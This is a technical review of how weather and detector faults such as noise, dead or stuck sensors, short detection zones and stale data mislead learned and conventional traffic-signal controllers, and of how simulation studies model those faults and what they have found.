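The available comparison for lidar comes from a junction in Baltimore, where Ansariyar and colleagues compared roadside lidar with video cameras in snow, rain and sun. In one hour of snow in January 2024, the lidar counted 824 vehicles and the cameras 891, a difference of 7.5 percent. Nearly a third of that difference came from one right-turn movement, where the lidar counted 2 vehicles and the cameras 23. The researchers suspect that snow worsened a blind spot near the lidar. The two devices' counts differed most in rain and least in snow. Nobody made an independent count, so the study can't show which device was wrong or whether both missed the same vehicles.

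Minnesota Transportation Research's *Using alternative technologies to detect vehicles at signalized intersections* (2024) describes field tests of high-definition cameras and radar at six junctions in the Twin Cities. The researchers also interviewed signal operators, who blamed wind, snow and rain for most failures and said the failures often required costly site visits. The operators wanted heated lenses, sun shields and central monitoring. CTS's *Project explores alternative sensing technology to detect bikes, EVs*, a summary from the University of Minnesota's transport research centre, also reports that weather can greatly affect performance. Weather is therefore still a practical problem with equipment much newer than the Illinois cameras.

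### A current neural-network detector

Most of the field tests above predate the neural networks that now find vehicles in video. Elshebli and colleagues tested a more recent system from a footbridge over a two-lane highway in Győr, Hungary. YOLOv8s, a small, fast, pretrained network, detected vehicles in each frame, and a program called SORT linked the detections into tracks. The system counted a vehicle when its track crossed a line on the road. The team kept all settings the same so that only the conditions changed, and recorded for one hour in each condition from each of three positions on the footbridge.

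On clear days, the system missed between 1.3 and 2.4 percent of vehicles, and 2.2 to 2.6 percent of its counts were false. In fog, it missed between 4.3 and 5.4 percent, and about 3.5 percent of its counts were false. In daytime rain, it missed more vehicles than on clear days but fewer than in fog, and it made hardly any more false counts than in clear weather. At night, both error rates were below 1 percent, even in rain.

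Darkness may still be a problem despite the good results at night. Street lamps lit the road, and there was much less traffic than in the morning rush hour, when the team made the daytime recordings. Fewer vehicles therefore hid one another, and Elshebli and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate this effect from that of lighting. The rain also caused some of the errors seen in the older tests, including false detections from headlights and wet pavement.

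Vehicles are also easier to count on a highway than at a signal. In Győr most vehicles kept moving, and the program sometimes lost track of one that braked sharply near the counting line. At a signal, vehicles routinely brake and stop. The test included no snow and no fog at night, and one person made all the reference counts, though fog makes counting harder for people too. Elshebli and colleagues' system scored at least 0.95 in every condition on the F1 measure, which combines missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect detector, but they cite a study of ordinary public webcams in which the best YOLOv8 version scored only 0.75.

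Tests on still images also indicate that combined weather is harder than fog alone. Patel, Agrawal and Nguyen added artificial weather to pictures from vehicle cameras in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Object Detectors in Adverse Weather Conditions* and found that eight YOLO detectors performed worst in fog mixed with snow or rain. The Győr rates are therefore better read as what a current camera can achieve from a good position with moving traffic, rather than as typical error rates at a junction.

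### Errors in both directions, on many detectors at once

Deleting some vehicles from the observation imitates only part of the effect of bad weather. In the field tests, the same detector could report too many vehicles and still miss real ones. In daytime snow in Illinois, 672 vehicles passed the upstream zones. Peek placed 1,538 calls there, yet missed 23 percent of the vehicles.

Missed and false calls can also cancel out in a total. From one camera position in the Győr fog, the average rates imply that the system would find about 946 of every 1,000 vehicles and add about 35 false ones. The total would be about 981, only 19 short, despite almost 90 errors. A missed car in one lane and a false one in the next leave the total unchanged, but they can make the wrong signal phase look busier.

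Bad weather also affects many detectors together. When the Iteris camera switched to its fail-safe mode in fog, it placed constant calls in all six zones at once. On one January morning it did so for 109 of 120 minutes. If each zone had instead failed independently in 10 percent of minutes, all six would have failed together in only one minute in a million. A test that draws each detector's errors independently will therefore almost never produce this kind of failure.

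How far the errors spread depends on their cause. Dense fog can cover every approach to a junction and the neighbouring junctions too. A low sun blinds only the cameras that face it, and headlight reflections depend on which lanes have traffic. The effects also vary over time. During the foggy hour at one position in Győr, the share of correct counts fell to about 78 percent early on, then rose to around 97 percent as visibility improved.

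Adding a second type of sensor helps only to the extent that the same weather does not disturb both. In Idaho, the false call rate in snow was 10.1 percent for the two systems that combined video with radar, slightly below the 12.4 percent for video alone but above the 7.0 percent for the single radar unit. Three hours of snow are too few to rank the devices, but the results do not support assuming that two sensors on the same pole will fail independently in a storm.

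## How a wrong reading becomes a wrong signal decision

For example, a two-phase junction might have twelve cars waiting in one east–west lane and three in the other, with eight and six in the north–south lanes. If the controller gives green to the phase with the longest queue in any one lane, east–west should go first. But if the detector on the twelve-car lane is stuck at zero, the longest east–west queue the controller detects is three, so it gives green to north–south, where the longest queue is eight.

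The usual design doesn't check sensor readings before the controller uses them. *MDRC* (2026), which proposes adding a check, describes corrupted observations passing directly from the sensors into the controller. The error is easier to follow in the longest-queue rule than in a trained network, which is far more complicated.

### One dead detector, decision by decision

Suppose each decision starts a 20-second turn, with 15 seconds of green and 5 seconds for changing the lights. The Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* estimates that n queued cars need 3 + 2n seconds to clear, so each lane with a green can release six cars per turn. Each turn, four new cars then join the twelve-car lane, and one joins each of the other lanes. The junction can handle this traffic because, in every six turns, the busy lane needs four greens and the north–south lanes need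 one.

The table shows how the true queues change while the busy lane's detector reports zero. The east–west column lists the busy lane first, and the last column shows how long that lane's queue would be if the detector worked.

| Decision | East–west queues | North–south queues | Longest queues reported (E–W, N–S) | Green | Busy lane with a working detector |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 12, 3 | 8, 6 | 3, 8 | North–south | 12 |
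| 2 | 16, 4 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 | East–west | 10 |
| 3 | 14, 1 | 4, 2 | 1, 4 | North–south | 8 |
| 4 | 18, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | East–west | 12 |
| 5 | 16, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | North–south | 10 |
| 6 | 20, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | East–west | 8 |
| 7 | 18, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | North–south | 6 |
| 8 | 22, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | East–west | 10 |

The busy lane still gets a green every second turn because the few cars in the lane beside it call the same phase. An average of three cars leave per turn and four arrive, so the hidden queue grows by about three cars a minute. After a little over eight minutes it reaches 40 cars, or roughly 300 metres at the 25 feet per car that FHWA assumes.

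Each wrong decision also changes the next readings. North–south gets more green than it needs, so its queues almost vanish, and by the fifth decision its green releases four cars when it could release twelve. At the eighth decision, 26 cars are waiting but the observation contains only four, which would be normal for a quiet junction.

The damage also continues after the fault is fixed. If a technician repairs the detector when the queue has reached 40 cars, and east–west then stays green, six cars leave and four arrive each turn, so the queue shrinks by only two. Clearing it takes about six minutes, during which north–south gets no green. A junction with more spare capacity would recover faster. This may help explain why Al Rafi and colleagues found that the largest losses in their benchmark tended to occur on congested networks, although one of the most congested networks had only a small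 loss.

### What the longest queue and the signal's clock can protect

The example uses the same kind of input as the controller that Rodrigues and Azevedo trained. They define the input for phase p as

s_p = max q_l, over all lanes l that phase p serves

where q_l is the number of cars queued in lane l. Now change the second east–west lane from three cars to ten. With the busy lane's detector stuck at zero, the longest reported east–west queue is ten instead of twelve. That still beats eight, so the fault no longer changes the decision. A controller that added up the lanes would still get it wrong, because the east–west total would drop from 22 to 10, below the north–south total of 14.

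This protection depends on the traffic in the second lane. If only one car per turn joins that lane, its queue is down to five cars at the next decision, and north–south gets the green with nine. With a working detector, east–west would have kept the green with ten. If four cars per turn join each east–west lane, the second lane's queue is a good guide to the hidden one, which never exceeds 14 cars. Traffic often differs more between real lanes. At the junction that Rodrigues and Azevedo modelled, each lane serves a single movement, and average demand ranged from about 13 to 219 vehicles per half hour.

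The maximum offers no protection when every lane of a phase reads zero, which can happen when one camera covers the whole approach. Rodrigues and Azevedo tested this case separately and measured larger losses than when lanes failed individually. The maximum also does not filter out overcounts. If false calls raised the six-car north–south lane to 13, north–south would get the green even with all the other detectors working.

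Detector faults don't affect their second input, the signal clock's record of the time since each phase last had green. If both east–west detectors were stuck at zero, the longest-queue rule would keep north–south green indefinitely, but the time since the last east–west green would grow by 20 seconds per turn. A network with this input can learn to end such a wait.

The clock is less useful when only one lane's detector has failed. In the table, east–west gets a green every second turn, so its waiting time stays short while its queue grows. A network trained only on perfect data might also misuse the clock. If it normally skips a phase only when no cars are waiting, it may learn to treat a long time without green as a sign that the road is empty.

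### Why a lasting undercount does more harm than random noise

Suppose the busy lane's reading is randomly 12 cars too high or 12 too low at each decision. A queue of 12 then reads as either 0 or 24, so the first decision is wrong half the time. But once the queue has grown to 22, it reads as 10 or 34, and both are well above the one or two cars waiting north–south. The random error doesn't grow with the queue, so a long queue still gets a green. By contrast, a detector stuck at zero misses the whole queue, however long it is.

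Tests of the two kinds of error fit this reasoning. *CoordLight* (2026), which describes traffic partly by the position of the first vehicle in each lane, reports that random errors in this position, with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 30 metres, worsened performance only gradually. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) tested detectors that missed a share of the vehicles and so always undercounted. Queue-based max pressure performed markedly worse as that share rose. The number of affected lanes mattered much less within the range tested.

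These experiments used different controllers and corrupted different quantities, so they don't compare errors of equal size. Among the sensing faults in the benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, dead detectors had the smallest median effect and short detection zones had the largest. Both faults cause undercounts, so the direction of an error doesn't by itself determine the damage.

Engineers of conventional systems already treat undercounts as the more serious problem. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of SURTRAC corrected underestimated queues but accepted overestimates, which only give the controller extra time. Another study they cite found that moderate overestimation improved adaptive control. FHWA notes that a failed detector normally places a constant call. Under actuated control, the phase it serves then runs to the maximum green every cycle, which wastes time but doesn't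 strand anyone. A learned controller that uses vehicle counts may instead leave cars waiting, because the same failed detector gives it a count of zero.

### Inputs that never came up in training

The longest-queue rule gives a predictable answer for any set of queues, but a neural network may not. Training fits the network's weights to the situations that occur in the simulator. For any other input, the network still outputs a value for each phase, but those values may not make sense because training did not cover that input.

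A dead detector easily produces such inputs. The busy lane in the example receives 720 cars an hour. If they arrive at random, the chance that none arrives during a full minute of red is about six in a million, but a dead detector gives the controller a reading of zero every time. Rodrigues and Azevedo give this as a reason for using the maximum, which can replace an odd combination such as zero and ten with an ordinary ten. Even so, a controller became unreliable and very sensitive to small changes in its inputs when they exposed it to failures it had never trained with.

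A network can also respond in the wrong direction, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a longer queue raises the value the network gives to the signal phase serving it. Chen and colleagues describe research on simpler decision rules that guarantee a consistent direction of response. Controllers that take video directly as input have no separate queue count, but they can also receive images unlike any in their training data.

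### How the error spreads to other junctions

A detection error at one junction can disrupt traffic at neighbouring junctions, even if their own detectors work perfectly. While the hidden queue grows, fewer cars reach the junction downstream. If the queue fills the road, it blocks the junction upstream, and cars there cannot move even on green. When the lane later gets enough green time, the waiting cars reach the downstream junction in a surge.

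Some controllers also share detector data directly. Under max pressure, a queue on the road between two junctions counts as demand at the junction ahead and as an obstacle at the junction behind. If 12 cars are waiting on that road and 15 more are waiting to enter it, the phase that would let those 15 in has a pressure of 15 − 12 = 3. If the road's detector wrongly reads zero, the pressure rises to 15. The junction behind then sends more cars into the road just as the junction ahead stops giving it green.

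Messages between controllers can carry the error further. In *HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each controller combines its own readings with messages from adjacent junctions, then sends a new message that its neighbours use at their next decision. These messages are meant to fill gaps left by missing detectors, but they can also spread the effect of a wrong reading beyond the nearest junctions. How much harm this does depends on how the controllers have learned to use the messages.

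### When the reward is wrong too

Most controllers do not keep learning on the street. One that does has a further problem, because it also calculates its reward from the same detectors. Rodrigues and Azevedo chose a reward based on queues partly because it is easy to obtain at a real junction. The table applies their reward, with the sign corrected, to the first turn of the example.

| Phase given green | Reward from the true queues | Reward from the faulty readings |
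|---|---:|---:|
| East–west | +27 | −9 |
| North–south | −57 | +48 |

Because of the fault, a north–south green earns the higher reward even though it makes the real traffic situation worse, so further training would make the controller more likely to choose it again. Repairing the detector would not immediately undo this, because the controller's weights would stay altered until new experience corrected them.

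A simulator can avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues set the readings of some lanes to zero for a whole simulated hour but still calculate the reward from the true number of waiting vehicles. The controller can then learn which decisions work despite the missing inputs. On a street, the controller would need a separate source for the reward, such as vehicle travel times.

### Delay and danger

In all these examples, the faults cause delay but don't give crossing streams a green at the same time, because the controller can only choose among phases.

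Other signal timings control the change from one phase to the next. The minimum green keeps a light from changing back too soon, which could surprise drivers and cause rear-end crashes. FHWA gives typical values of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on fast main roads and 2 to 5 seconds for left turns. The clearance times follow the green and consist of a yellow light and usually a short period of red in which vehicles can leave the junction before the next green.

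US rules give a learned controller little freedom to change the yellow and red clearance intervals. Wisconsin DOT's text of the national manual recommends 3 to 6 seconds of yellow and doesn't allow its length to vary from cycle to cycle within a timing plan. The signal may not shorten the red clearance either, but it may extend it if a detector predicts that a driver will run the red light. A failed detector can therefore prevent this extension but can't shorten the basic interval. FHWA reports that well-timed yellow intervals reduce red-light running by 36 to 50 percent and crashes by 8 to 14 percent.

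If a learned controller requests a change that the rules forbid, the signal equipment can block it. In the benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, the signal drops such a request and keeps the current phase. Erratic requests then cause delays, but they don't shorten a clearance interval.

The conflict monitor is a separate circuit that checks the signal's outputs for dangerous faults, such as conflicting greens. When it detects one, it switches the junction to flashing lights, which should be red in every direction under the Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual*. The monitor doesn't check whether the controller has chosen a sensible phase, so it would not be triggered by a signal that gives green to an empty road while 22 cars wait on the other one.

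Maximum greens limit delay, but they may also depend on detectors. FHWA describes them as a guard against broken detectors that would otherwise hold a green for too long. But the timer starts only when there is a call for a conflicting phase. If the detectors for the waiting cars are stuck at zero, they never place that call, and the green can continue without limit. Engineers can prevent this with a setting called recall, which places a call for a phase whether or not a detector has registered anyone.

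Long delays can become dangerous when people stop obeying the signal. A research report for TxDOT found that video systems had caused excessive delay and red-light violations by failing to detect vehicles. Clearance times offer little protection against such violations, because a driver who gives up waiting may enter the junction long after those times have ended. Missing a moving vehicle can also be dangerous. If the controller ends a green without detecting a fast car close to the junction, the driver has to either brake hard or continue through the yellow.

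Pedestrians are at risk if the signal doesn't register them and they cross anyway. Someone who starts across an 18-metre (60-foot) road when the parallel traffic gets a green needs about 17 seconds at 3.5 feet per second, one of the walking speeds in the FHWA manual. If the controller ends the green after 7 seconds and the vehicle clearance times add 5, the person has covered about 13 metres when the cross traffic gets its green. A registered pedestrian call would have held the green until the pedestrian clearance interval ended. Pedestrian recall provides that time in every cycle, even if the push button is broken.

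Chen and colleagues describe a learned controller that enforces minimum green times for pedestrians and blocks signal changes while it detects someone in the crosswalk. If the pedestrian detector failed, only the minimum green times would still work. Such designs are rare. In a survey that Chen and colleagues cite, only one of 160 papers on learned signal control took pedestrians into account. The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues simulates only vehicles, so it can't show how detector faults affect pedestrians.

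## How tests imitate noisy and failed sensors

A traffic simulator gives the controller exact readings, so researchers have to add errors themselves. They usually do this with a short piece of code that changes the readings before they reach the controller, without altering the simulation itself. In the formulas below, q is the reading a perfect detector would give for one lane, such as the number of queued vehicles, and z is the reading the controller receives.

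### Random noise

Additive Gaussian noise adds a random error to every reading:

z = q + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and about two thirds of them are smaller than the standard deviation σ. This imitates a working detector that sometimes counts a little too high and sometimes a little too low. Al Rafi and colleagues test σ = 3, 5, 10 and 20. They widened the range of a model from Aslani, Mesgari and Wiering (2017), who varied sensor noise in a simulation of central Tehran.

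The benchmark gives no unit for σ, but it describes recovering the true vehicle count behind a noisy sensor, so the unit is presumably vehicles per lane. That would make the upper settings very severe. For two lanes with 12 and 8 queued cars, the four noise levels would make the shorter queue appear longer in about 17, 29, 39 and 44 percent of readings, where 50 percent would be no better than guessing.

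A vehicle count can't be negative, yet this formula gives an empty lane a negative reading half the time. Al Rafi and colleagues don't say how they handle these readings, but their results suggest that they set them to zero. For the unprotected controller, the average delay they report rises by about 0.4 per unit of σ on all ten road networks. Setting negative readings to zero raises an empty lane's average reading by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, whereas noise centred on zero would otherwise leave the average unchanged.

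The benchmark appears to calculate delay and queue length from the corrupted readings. On its least congested network, the average queue rises from 14 to 81 vehicles as the noise increases from σ = 3 to σ = 20, while travel time rises only from 40 to 42 seconds. A queue of 81 is impossible there, because about 1,700 vehicles enter the network each hour and each stays for 42 seconds, which puts only about 20 vehicles in the network at a time. Travel time, the benchmark's main measure, doesn't show this problem.

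Clipping also keeps the noise from averaging out to zero. At σ = 20, the average reading would be 8 vehicles for an empty lane and 14 for a lane with 10 vehicles, so the average difference would shrink from 10 vehicles to 6.

Other studies add Gaussian noise to different quantities. *CoordLight*, for example, adds it to the reported position of the first vehicle in each lane, with σ in metres. An error of 10 metres is only about two car lengths, so it can't be compared with an error of 10 vehicles.

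Bounded uniform noise has a strict limit:

z = q + k · u, with u drawn evenly from −1 to 1

Uniform noise makes every error between −k and +k equally likely and rules out larger ones, which suits a detector with a known tolerance. *MDRC* sets k to 3.5 and 4.0, giving standard deviations of about 2.0 and 2.3. It uses the same two values to scale its Gaussian noise, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of k is stronger than uniform noise between −k and +k. Its standard deviation is about 1.7 times as large, and its errors have no upper limit.

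Both kinds of noise lack memory, because each decision brings a new error that is unrelated to the last one. They also ignore the traffic. A loop that counts every car twice is right on an empty road and wrong by 20 after 20 cars have passed, and it errs in the same direction all day. A simple formula for a steady undercount is

z = (1 − r) · q

where r is the share of vehicles the detector misses. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* varies both r and the share of lanes with the fault, holding one at 30 percent while changing the other. With both at 30 percent, the detectors miss only about 9 percent of all vehicles if traffic is spread evenly over the lanes, which is a mild test.

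### Readings set to zero

A mask imitates a dead detector or a lost message by multiplying each reading by one or zero:

z = m · q, with m = 1 for a working detector and m = 0 for a failed one

The tester can choose which detectors fail or draw them at random. *MDRC* chooses them. Its 25 percent mask removes the sensor for the western approach of each junction, and its 50 percent mask also removes the eastern one. Two milder settings each remove 12.5 percent of the data, one by disabling single sensors and the other by disabling whole junctions.

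Which approaches lose their sensors matters as much as the percentage that do. Opposing movements often share a green, so losing west and east together can leave an east–west phase with only zeros as input. If north and east failed instead, each pair of opposing approaches would still have one working sensor. Only two of the six ways to lose two out of four approaches remove an opposing pair, and *MDRC* tests one of them.

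Researchers can also mask recorded data. *MDRC* takes an hour of second-by-second readings from 12 detector channels at a real junction, switches off half of the channels, and compares the reconstructed values with the recording. This keeps the patterns of real traffic, but it can't test signal control because recorded vehicles don't react to changes in signal timing.

Tests that mask readings also differ in whether they flag the missing ones to the controller. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023), a theoretical study, assumes that a program always receives notice when an observation is lost. The reconstruction step in *MDRC* also requires missing entries to be marked. In the benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, however, a dead detector sends an ordinary zero. Results from tests that flag missing readings therefore don't apply to detectors that fail without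 warning.

### Failures that last the whole run

A random mask must specify how long each failure lasts. In the simplest version, each detector fails with probability p at the start of a run and stays failed throughout. Al Rafi and colleagues use p = 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in simulated one-hour runs. They justify the lower values with field data on freeway loops and describe the upper ones as stress settings.

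Hu and colleagues test failure probabilities from 0 to 40 percent in 10-point steps. For each failed lane, they set the number of waiting vehicles and the total number of vehicles to zero but leave the current signal phase intact. They draw a new set of failed lanes for every one-hour run and evaluate each controller on 100 different traffic files.

Repeated draws matter most when p is low. At a junction with 12 lanes and p = 0.05, the chance that no detector fails is 54 percent. When one does fail, the effect depends on how busy its lane is. Al Rafi and colleagues evaluate their unprotected controller only once in each setting, with a single random seed. Their results for a single junction at the lowest failure rate may therefore come from a run with no failure, or with a failure only in a lane with little traffic.

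Independent draws also rarely make every lane of an approach fail at once. If an approach has three lanes and p = 0.1, all three fail together in one run out of a thousand. Hu and colleagues therefore also test grouped failures. At each junction, with a probability of up to 30 percent, they pick one direction at random and set the readings for all its lanes to zero.

The percentages in the two tests measure different things. A 40 percent lane failure rate removes 40 percent of the readings on average. A 30 percent direction failure rate removes one of four approaches in 30 percent of cases, or only 7.5 percent of approaches overall. But independent lane failures would need to occur at a rate of about 42 percent to disable all three lanes of a given approach 7.5 percent of the time.

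Simulating a detector failure for the whole run works for loop detectors that are permanently dead. It doesn't test how the controller responds when a detector fails mid-run, or when the detector recovers and suddenly reports the long queue that built up in the meantime.

### Failures that come in bursts

Rodrigues and Azevedo let each detector switch between working and failed during a four-hour run, using a two-state Markov process. At every time step, a working detector has a fixed chance of failing and a failed one has a fixed chance of recovering. A failed detector reports zero.

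In the first version, the chance of failing is 1 percent per step and the chance of recovering is 5 percent. Let D be the long-run share of time that a detector is down. Failures and recoveries must balance, so

D × 0.05 = (1 − D) × 0.01

D = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.167

The average outage lasts 1/0.05 = 20 steps, and the average working period lasts 1/0.01 = 100 steps. The second version divides both probabilities by ten, so the sensor is down for the same share of the time, but the average outage lasts ten times as long.

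| | Short outages | Long outages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of failing per step | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of recovering per step | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of time down | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Average outage | 20 steps | 200 steps |
| Average outage, if a step is 10 seconds | 3 min 20 s | 33 min 20 s |
| Outages per detector in four hours, if a step is 10 seconds | 12 | 1.2 |

Rodrigues and Azevedo don't state the length of a step, so the last two rows use an assumed length of 10 seconds, the time between decisions. If a step were one second, the average outages would last 20 and 200 seconds, and many of the short ones would affect only two or three decisions.

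Outage lengths also vary widely around the averages. Half of the short outages end within 14 steps, but about one in twenty lasts longer than 58. With 16 lane detectors, between two and three are down at a typical moment, and all 16 work only about 5 percent of the time.

The same probabilities can produce a mild or a harsh test, depending on where the simulation applies them. Rodrigues and Azevedo apply them either to individual lanes, before the controller's software picks the longest queue for each phase, or to the phase's input afterwards. If a phase serves four lanes that fail independently, all four fail at once less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the fault applies to the phase's input instead, that input is falsely zero 17 percent of the time.

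The third scenario is easier to interpret because nothing in it is random. The readings for one lane or one phase are zero for two hours in the middle of the four-hour run, so a tester can compare the traffic before, during and after the outage.

The burst model is the most realistic of these failure patterns, but its single recovery rate can't produce the mix seen in California's loops, where some detectors were dead all year and others failed for a day. It also assumes that detectors fail independently. To imitate the failure of a shared cabinet or data link, a tester could use one on-off process for all the detectors connected to it.

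### Short detection zones

A detector with a short range works correctly but covers only part of the queue:

z = number of vehicles within d metres of the stop line

Al Rafi and colleagues set d to 10, 20, 50 and 100 metres. At 25 feet (7.6 metres) per queued car, these zones hold about one, three, seven and thirteen cars. The distances come from traffic detector handbooks, which list coverage of a few metres to about 35 for loop installations, up to roughly 60 for video, and close to 100 only for special designs for high-speed roads.

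A short zone is a property of the equipment, so engineers would know about it before they installed a controller. The test therefore shows what happens if they use a controller trained on longer stretches of road without adapting it. It leaves out the second detector that many junctions have further upstream, which can register a long queue even though the stretch in between is unmonitored. The formula also assumes that the detector finds every vehicle inside the zone.

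### Several faults at once

Four other settings combine a short zone, Gaussian noise and dead detectors. Al Rafi and colleagues chose severities that they think could occur together in the field.

| Setting | Detection zone | Noise σ | Chance that a detector fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C1 | 100 m | 3 | 0.05 |
| C2 | 50 m | 3 | 0.10 |
| C3 | 20 m | 3 | 0.20 |
| C4 | 10 m | 5 | 0.25 |

If σ is in vehicles, the last setting is hard to reconcile with real equipment. A 10-metre zone holds one queued car, so the typical error would be five times the largest correct reading. A loop of that length may miss a car or count it twice, but it would not count six cars where only one fits. C4 therefore tests a controller with almost no usable vehicle data, and C3 comes close to doing the same.

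When faults are combined, the order of calculations also matters. If the code sets a dead detector to zero, then adds noise and replaces negative readings with zero, the detector no longer stays at zero and, at σ = 3, would report 1.2 vehicles on average. A tester who wants a stuck-at-zero fault has to set the detector to zero after adding the noise.

### Stale readings

Late data give the controller a correct reading of an earlier moment:

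z(t) = q(t − d)

Here d is the delay. It can be constant, but *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, points out that delays in real networks vary and that some messages never arrive. *Digital Twin-assisted belief-state reinforcement learning for latency-robust ISAC in 6G networks* (2026), a study of mobile networks, models delay in a way that would also work for traffic. It draws each delay from a bell curve, replaces negative delays with zero, rounds to the simulator's time step, and adds measurement noise to the delayed reading.

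If the software repeats the last value whenever a message is lost, and each message has a 50 percent chance of being lost, the value in use is one step old on average but at least three steps old one time in eight. A time stamp on each message would show its age. *CALF* (2026) lists time stamps among the standard remedies in control engineering, so a test should specify whether the controller receives them.

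Hu and colleagues apply faults only to the messages between neighbouring controllers. They test delays of up to five steps, gaps of up to five steps between updates, and losses of up to 50 percent. The controllers decide every 10 seconds, so the longest delay is 50 seconds. Al Rafi and colleagues test delays of 20 to 60 seconds in the signal's response to a command. Neither study tests late data from a junction's own detectors.

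### Stuck-on readings

For a controller that uses queues or occupancy, a tester can imitate a stuck-on detector with

z = c, with c greater than zero

The constant c could be the last correct reading or the value for a full lane. For a controller that uses vehicle counts from a loop detector, the same fault produces a zero instead.

None of the traffic studies in this section tests a sensor stuck on. Rodrigues and Azevedo, Hu and colleagues, Al Rafi and colleagues, and *MDRC* all represent a failed sensor as a reading of zero. Gaussian and uniform noise sometimes make a reading too high, but only until the next draw replaces it. The studies don't test swapped lane labels either, though swapping them would take only one line of code.

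A stuck-on reading can seriously delay other traffic. Suppose a controller always gives green to the longest queue, and an empty lane permanently reads 10. The signal will keep that lane green until another phase has a queue of more than 10, and will return to it once the other queues fall below 10. If the stuck reading is higher than any the other detectors can produce, the other phases never get a green unless a maximum green time forces a change. With a 50-metre detection zone, a stuck reading of about eight would be enough.

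### Searching for the worst case

Random tests measure what happens under typical errors. A worst-case search looks for the most harmful error within a fixed bound:

maximize the harm from z, subject to |z − q| ≤ k for every reading

The bound k limits how far any single reading may be from the truth. Security researchers search for readings within this bound to imitate an attacker who manipulates sensor data. *MDRC* includes two such searches. One looks for readings that change the controller's choice as much as possible, and the other looks for readings that lead to choices with a low expected value.

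Worst-case errors differ from random noise even in a simple case. The controller that serves the longest queue might face 12 cars in the longest east–west lane and 8 in the longest north–south lane. If each reading can be off by at most three cars, the worst case is readings of 9 and 11, which give the green to the wrong phase. Uniform noise with the same limit reverses the order in only about 6 percent of decisions. In a network with dozens of inputs, the harmful combination may be so rare that a random test never produces it.

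An exact search would also provide a guarantee, because if the worst error within the bound leaves a decision unchanged, so does every other error within it. For a neural network, however, the search is usually approximate and may miss the worst error. It also tends to measure harm one decision at a time, while congestion builds up over many. In the tests of *MDRC*, uniform noise sometimes increased travel time more than the errors found by either search at the same nominal strength, so those searches didn't find the errors that were worst for traffic.

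Weather causes errors regardless of whether they would mislead the controller. Fog hides distant cars whether or not they matter for the next green, and wet roads cause false calls where headlights happen to shine. These errors can also be far larger than the bound. With k = 4, a worst-case search can't make a lane of 12 cars read zero, although a camera in dense fog might miss most of them. The search may also combine small errors in opposite directions across neighbouring lanes in a way that no storm would produce. A good result in such a test therefore shows that the controller resists small errors of any pattern, but not that it can cope with snow or fog.

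## What tests with noisy and failed sensors have found

In 2017, Aslani and colleagues tested learned controllers in a simulation of Tehran's road network under several levels of sensor noise, as well as heavy traffic, double parking and pedestrians crossing the road. Rodrigues and Azevedo later called this one of the few comprehensive evaluations of its kind, but it did not show how controllers based on deep neural networks would perform. In 2019, Rodrigues and Azevedo tested such controllers with detectors that fail completely.

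### Failed detectors at a single junction

Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated a sixteen-lane junction with traffic volumes that loop detectors had recorded at a real junction between 7 and 11 on a weekday morning. They ran every experiment ten times. With working detectors, trips took an average of 202 seconds under the learned controller, 300 under actuated control and 341 under an optimized fixed-time plan. A trip with no delay would take about 67 seconds.

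The researchers then made detectors fail in the three patterns described earlier: short bursts, outages ten times as long, and a single two-hour outage. The table gives the average travel time under the learned controller, in seconds.

| Failure pattern | Single lanes, with dropout | Single lanes, without dropout | Whole phases, with dropout | Whole phases, without dropout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
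| Short bursts | 222 | 315 | 286 | 355 |
| Long outages | 233 | 259 | 281 | 437 |
| One two-hour outage | 215 | 223 | 234 | 241 |

Researchers normally use dropout to stop a neural network from memorizing its training examples. At each training step, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, so the network can't come to depend on any one of them. It learns several partly redundant ways to value a phase, which draw on different combinations of inputs. After training, all the units are active. If one lane's sensor then falsely reads zero, the parts of the network that rely on other lanes, or on the time since the last green, can still favour the right phase.

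Dropout made the most difference in the harshest test, where long outages cut off data for whole signal phases. Travel time more than doubled without dropout, from 202 to 437 seconds, but rose by only 39 percent with it. When the detectors worked, controllers with and without dropout performed about equally well.

With dropout, short bursts and long outages gave results within 11 seconds of each other. Without it, short bursts did more harm than long outages when single lanes failed, but less harm when whole phases failed. Rodrigues and Azevedo don't explain this reversal. Short bursts make the readings jump ten times as often, which may disrupt a network's control more than a steady gap does, but that wouldn't explain why they did less harm when whole phases failed.

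The learned controller with dropout beat actuated and fixed-time control in every failure scenario. The paper concludes this about the learned controller in general, but the version without dropout was slower than actuated control in three of the six cases and slower than the fixed-time plan in two. The dropout version's lead was small when whole phases failed. Under long outages, it averaged 281 seconds with a standard deviation of 31 seconds, so some of its ten runs were probably slower than actuated control's 300 seconds.

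The comparison is uneven in other ways too. The actuated controller had perfect data throughout, which makes the learned controller's result more impressive. But the actuated controller also used the simulator's default settings, and better timings might have narrowed the gap. The learned controllers in the table had trained with the same kind of failure used in the test. A controller trained without it had some extremely long travel times.

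All the failure tests used ordinary morning traffic, in which the learned controller led actuated control by almost 100 seconds. With 30 percent less traffic and working detectors, the two were 3 seconds apart. After a simulated event that sent extra cars through the junction, they were 13 seconds apart. A much smaller loss from faulty detectors would reverse leads of this size.

### Missing data in larger networks

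Tests on a single junction can't show how faults affect a network. In *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023) started from the design of Rodrigues and Azevedo, changed some details of the training, and gave each junction its own independent controller. They trained these controllers on a network of 3 junctions, then tested them with missing data on that network and on one with 30 junctions. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the traffic so that, with complete data, queues were about equally long in both networks.

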